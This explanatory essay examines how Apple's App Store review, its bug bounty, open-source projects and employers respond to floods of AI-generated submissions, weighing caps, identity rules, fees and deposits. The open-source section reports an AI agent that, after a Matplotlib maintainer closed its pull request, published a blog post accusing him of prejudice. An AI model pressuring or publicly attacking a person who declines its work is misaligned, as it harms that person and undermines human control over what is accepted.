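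Apple also pointed developers to a new help portal, expedited reviews and a separate process for bug fixes. In 2020 it had promised to stop delaying bug fixes over most guideline violations. In *The App Store review process needs fixing*, Friedman (2026) supports that policy but believes, based on other developers' complaints, that Apple has not kept to it. Friedman objects more broadly that reviewers check every update from every developer, including those with a decade of approved releases, while scams such as a fake LastPass app get through. An app can also load new features from its developer's server after approval, so a dishonest developer can hide features from reviewers and release them to users later.

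Apple has also tightened its written guidelines. It already told developers to avoid crowded categories, such as flashlight and fortune-telling apps, unless they had something unique to offer. On June 9, it added a warning that it may remove existing apps in such categories if they are "not updated, improved, or do not attract customers", according to 9to5Mac. Developers who repeatedly submit low-effort apps can lose their developer program membership. TechRound reports that Apple will notify developers before removing an app so that they can improve it.

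Under the June rule, Apple judges the app itself, so it does not need to know whether AI made it. But popularity is a crude test of value. An app with the bus timetable for one valley may have twelve downloads a month and still be what those twelve people need. With releases doubling and downloads almost flat, it will be hard for more apps, including good ones, to attract customers.

Apple revised its App Store guidelines again on October 16. Mendes (2026) describes the changes as targeting harmful content and deceptive practices in app review, in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*. They address what an app does and how honestly its developer presents it, which matters more to users than whether an agent submitted the app.

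### Does guideline 4.2.6 cover agents?

One of Apple's older rules concerns who submits an app. In June 2017, Apple banned apps made from commercial templates or by app-generation services. According to MacRumors, the ban hurt restaurants and shops that couldn't afford to have an app built from scratch. Apple softened the ban that December.

Under guideline 4.2.6 of its *App Review Guidelines*, Apple rejects an app made from a commercial template or by an app-generation service unless the person or business that supplies the app's content submits it. A template company may not do this for its clients, so a restaurant that uses a template for its own app has to submit the app itself. A service may, however, combine many clients in a single app, such as a restaurant finder.

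When a developer asks an agent to write an app and submit it from the developer's own account, the guideline applies only if the agent counts as an "app generation service". A product that turns a one-sentence request into a finished app fits that term fairly well, while a coding assistant that helps a programmer for months fits it less well, and there is no obvious line between them. If the developer wrote the app and the agent only filled in the listing, the guideline seems not to apply.

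If the agent does count, its user can argue that the developer is still the one submitting, because the account, the contract with Apple and the app's content all belong to the developer. GoodBarber, which sells an app builder, read the rule the same way after asking Apple's review team about it. In its reading, the account must belong to the content's creator, because Apple wants a contract with that person and not with the company behind the technology. GoodBarber has a commercial interest in a permissive reading, but this one fits the rule's wording and history.

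A more literal reading supports the opposite view, because the guideline separately prohibits app-generation services from submitting apps on behalf of clients. When one company's agent generates an app and then presses "Submit for Review", that company's software has arguably submitted it on the client's behalf, and the account holder may never have opened the listing.

The rule probably allows an agent to submit apps through the developer's own account. The problem in 2017 was that template companies published near-identical apps for many clients, and the revised rule required each client to take part. A developer who directs an agent is still taking part. It is less clear that the requirement serves its purpose if the developer approves everything without looking, since the rule covers only who submits the app, not how carefully they do it.

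Apple could clarify in a sentence how its rules apply to agents, but developers are still asking about simpler cases. In August 2026, a company that makes a booking app for studios asked on Apple's forum whether it could publish a separately branded version for each studio. *Guidelines 4.2.6 and 4.3*, the company's question, sets out two readings: the rule might cover only products that let customers assemble their own apps, or it might cover every version made for a client.

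Either reading would be difficult to enforce. When Apple began sending rejections in 2017, Dice (2017) suggested that reviewers might find template apps by looking for shared code. But apps that an AI model writes separately need not share any code. And if an agent only filled in the form, the app's code would contain no sign of it.

Apple's guideline 4.5.1 forbids scraping information from Apple's sites, including App Store Connect, but it probably doesn't apply to a developer whose agent reads the listing page. The guideline covers what apps may do, so it seems to restrict iPhone apps that collect data from Apple.

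In practice, platforms are more likely to reject an agent's work under their ordinary rules on accuracy. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) require a complete submission with working links and no placeholder text. Developers must describe new features specifically in their notes to reviewers, and Apple rejects generic descriptions, which language models easily produce. Screenshots must show the app in use. Wiseday's planner failed that requirement because most of its screenshots did not show the real app. An agent that adds slogans to its screenshots could make the same mistake, whoever owns the account.

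### Bug bounties

Apple has responded more strictly to submissions to its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In August 2026, it confirmed that it had capped the number of reports a researcher can have open at once, because of a flood of AI-generated claims. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* explains that a researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days before filing again, but can ask for a higher quota at any time.

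Apple capped bug reports to limit the work of checking them. *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (Chris, 2026) reports that AI tools find real flaws faster but also produce many poorly supported or false reports, and people still have to examine each one before Apple can confirm it. With a cap, Apple can limit that work without judging which reports came from AI.

Apple's quota system also blocked good reports. Bynario, a seven-person security company, reported eight exploits to Apple last year. This year it used ChatGPT and found more than 50 in three weeks, but the quota system stopped it when it tried to report five of them. One flaw, in an old part of macOS's screen-sharing feature, let someone with limited access read protected files and then take full control of the computer. It could have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted Bynario.

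The cap caused difficulty for Bynario because it counts reports regardless of quality, so someone who sends five serious reports reaches it as quickly as someone who sends five careless ones. Researchers can request a higher quota, which helps, but they have to ask while the flaw remains unfixed. A quota that grew with each confirmed report would better distinguish serious researchers from careless ones, although it would still slow down a newcomer with an important discovery.

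Restricting AI-assisted reports in general would be a mistake, judging by recent security updates. Apple fixed nearly 200 problems in one update in late July, and two versions of Chrome together fixed more than 1,000, more than the previous 23 versions combined. TechSpot presents these updates as the benefit of AI-assisted bug hunting.

### Open-source projects

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the same problem and less money to deal with it. Curl, a program that transfers data between computers, is in billions of devices and ran its own bug bounty. Before the wave of AI-written reports, its security team confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received. By 2025 the rate had fallen below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports on average to find a real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

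Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026. This removed the incentive to send speculative reports, but also the reward for careful researchers. Companies that depend on curl also lose if those researchers spend their time on a bug bounty program that still pays.

Software projects also receive proposed code changes, called pull requests. GitHub, which hosts most of the well-known projects, reported that developers merged about 43 million a month in 2025, 23% more than a year earlier. Like Apple's count, this figure does not show how many came from agents, and it leaves out those that maintainers rejected.

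Open-source maintainers have responded to AI-assisted contributions in different ways. Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring contributors to disclose AI assistance in August 2025, and later accepted AI-assisted changes only for problems its maintainers had already agreed to work on. In January 2026, the drawing tool tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Disclosure helps maintainers decide how closely to read a change, but it depends on contributors being honest. Closing all outside pull requests avoids that problem but also excludes good contributors.

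In one case, the maintainers knew they were dealing with an agent. In February 2026, an agent submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The agent's profile linked to a website that identified it as an AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project had reserved that task for human beginners. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

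The project refused the agent's contribution because it wanted a person to learn from the task, not because of the quality of the code. The agent was also easy to turn away because it had identified itself as an agent. If it had used an ordinary-looking profile, Shambaugh might well have reviewed the change like any other.

### Job applications

Employers are in a different position because they usually want only one of the applicants. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. The total includes applications people sent themselves with LinkedIn's quick-apply button as well as those made with AI, so the share from agents is unknown, as in the earlier counts. LinkedIn faces the same uncertainty when it enforces its rules against bots, described earlier.

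Many employers use software to sort applications, and some have added identity checks or returned to in-person interviews. In-person interviews work well against invented candidates because they are hard for an agent to attend. But they don't help employers handle the initial volume of applications, and they are hard on applicants who live far away or can't take a day off.

Automated sorting carries a more serious risk. When many employers use the same filter, the same error may lead all of them to reject an applicant, who may never learn why. Derek Mobley, a job seeker over 40, sued the software company Workday after employers that used its system rejected more than 100 of his applications. He argues that its screening discriminates by age, among other things, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over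 40, but had not decided whether the software discriminated.

More screening can also lead to more job applications. If software rejects most candidates within hours, each candidate has a reason to apply for more jobs, and an agent makes that easy. The employer then needs stricter screening. App review has a milder version of this cycle, in which developers resubmit the same app after a vague rejection, but they at least receive a stated reason.

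The table compares the four systems. The effects are uncertain, because each platform changed its rules while submissions were also changing.

| System | Volume | Main measure | Effect so far | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 378,000 submissions a week | Priority for updates, more automation | Average review of 1.5 days, much longer for some new apps | Unpredictable waits and formulaic rejections |
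| Apple's bug bounty | A sharp rise, with no total given | Cap on open reports | Less to check, but at least one serious flaw waited | It ignores the quality of the reports |
| Open-source projects | 43 million merged changes a month on GitHub in 2025 | Disclosure, no payments, or closure | Varies by project | Good contributors lose their reward or their way in |
| Job applications | 11,000 a minute on LinkedIn in 2025 | Automated sorting, interviews in person | Unclear | Rejection without a person or a reason |

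### Who pays for each response

Every response moves some of the cost of checking from the platform to someone else. The table shows where most of it ends up.

| Response | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Apple's limit on open bug reports | Productive researchers, and users whose software stays vulnerable |
| Identity check | The rule that an app's content provider must submit it | Small organisations without technical staff |
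| Disclosure | Ghostty's rule on AI assistance | Honest users of AI, if admitting it counts against them |
| Fee | A possible charge for app reviews | Hobbyists, and developers who update free apps often |
| Automated screening | Software that sorts apps or job applications | Honest people whom it wrongly rejects |
| Closure | Tldraw's end to outside contributions | Newcomers, and the project that loses their work |

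The 2017 template rule shows how an identity check can burden people it was not aimed at. A MacRumors reader whose firm ran computer systems for small businesses complained that the firm would now have to open developer accounts, submit apps and handle rejections for clients who did not know how. An agent could do much of that work today. If Apple read the guideline strictly, those clients would lose this cheap way to comply.

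The harm from automated screening can look small because it is spread across many developers. A 1% rate of wrongful rejections by Apple's software would mean 3,780 a week. Only Apple could see the pattern, because each developer would see one baffling rejection.

Apple does not charge for individual reviews, but Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, expects it to start. In his prediction, quoted by Tsai, the first submission would stay free, each app would get perhaps four updates a year, and developers could pay for more updates or a faster review. Shoemaker says his team discussed charging for reviews on more than one occasion, which makes the idea credible but does not mean that Apple has decided to do it.

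A fee can work because agents have made weak submissions so cheap to prepare. Submitting something is worthwhile when p × V > c, where p is the chance that the platform accepts it, V is the value of acceptance and c is the cost of preparing it. A careless bug report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 has an expected reward of $10, which justifies spending a dollar on an agent but not several hours of a person's time.

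A refundable deposit would change that. If the platform keeps a deposit of d whenever it rejects a report, sending one is worthwhile only when

p × V > c + (1 − p) × d.

With a deposit of $20, the careless sender would lose an average of $19.80 to gain $10, and would stop. A researcher whose reports are right 80% of the time would lose an average of $4, against an expected reward of $800. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a deposit targets poor submissions better than a flat fee or a cap. But the platform would also decide who loses the deposit, so Fabisevich would have paid for what looks like Apple's mistake.

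Shoemaker's version would charge for volume, which is a poor match for the current problem because the charges would fall mainly on updates, while the longest delays seem to affect new apps. If every app's first submission were free, somebody who published 100 disposable apps would pay only Apple's yearly $99, or 99 cents an app. Kevin Grant, a developer who releases frequent free updates, objected, in a comment on the prediction, that any fee would make each update lose money. He might respond by fixing bugs less often, which would also hurt his users.

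Burkhardt doubts that stricter standards for the store are enough and recalls Airport, a directory where people could once find apps that were still in testing. A similar directory could take hobby projects out of the main review queue. Apple would still have some reviewing to do, because it also reviews significant updates to test versions. For apps meant only for family and friends, Apple's guidelines already list alternatives to the store, such as installing directly from Xcode.

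Friedman would instead create a program for trusted developers, which would free reviewers to examine unfamiliar ones more closely. A long record of honest releases is better evidence than a fee that a developer can be trusted, and it is much harder for an agent to fake quickly. But one commenter on Tsai's blog called the idea a way to "pull the ladder up behind you", since new and small developers might never qualify. If Apple's reviewers have a fixed number of hours, though, some developers will have to wait, and newcomers already seem to be the ones waiting.

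Agents make an account's history a weaker basis for trust, because a developer with ten years of good releases may have handed the latest one to an agent. The history reflects the developer's past care, but the new age-rating answer may come from a model that misread the app. Lighter review would suit such an account only if the developer still checks what the agent enters, and Apple can't tell from the account's record whether that is happening.
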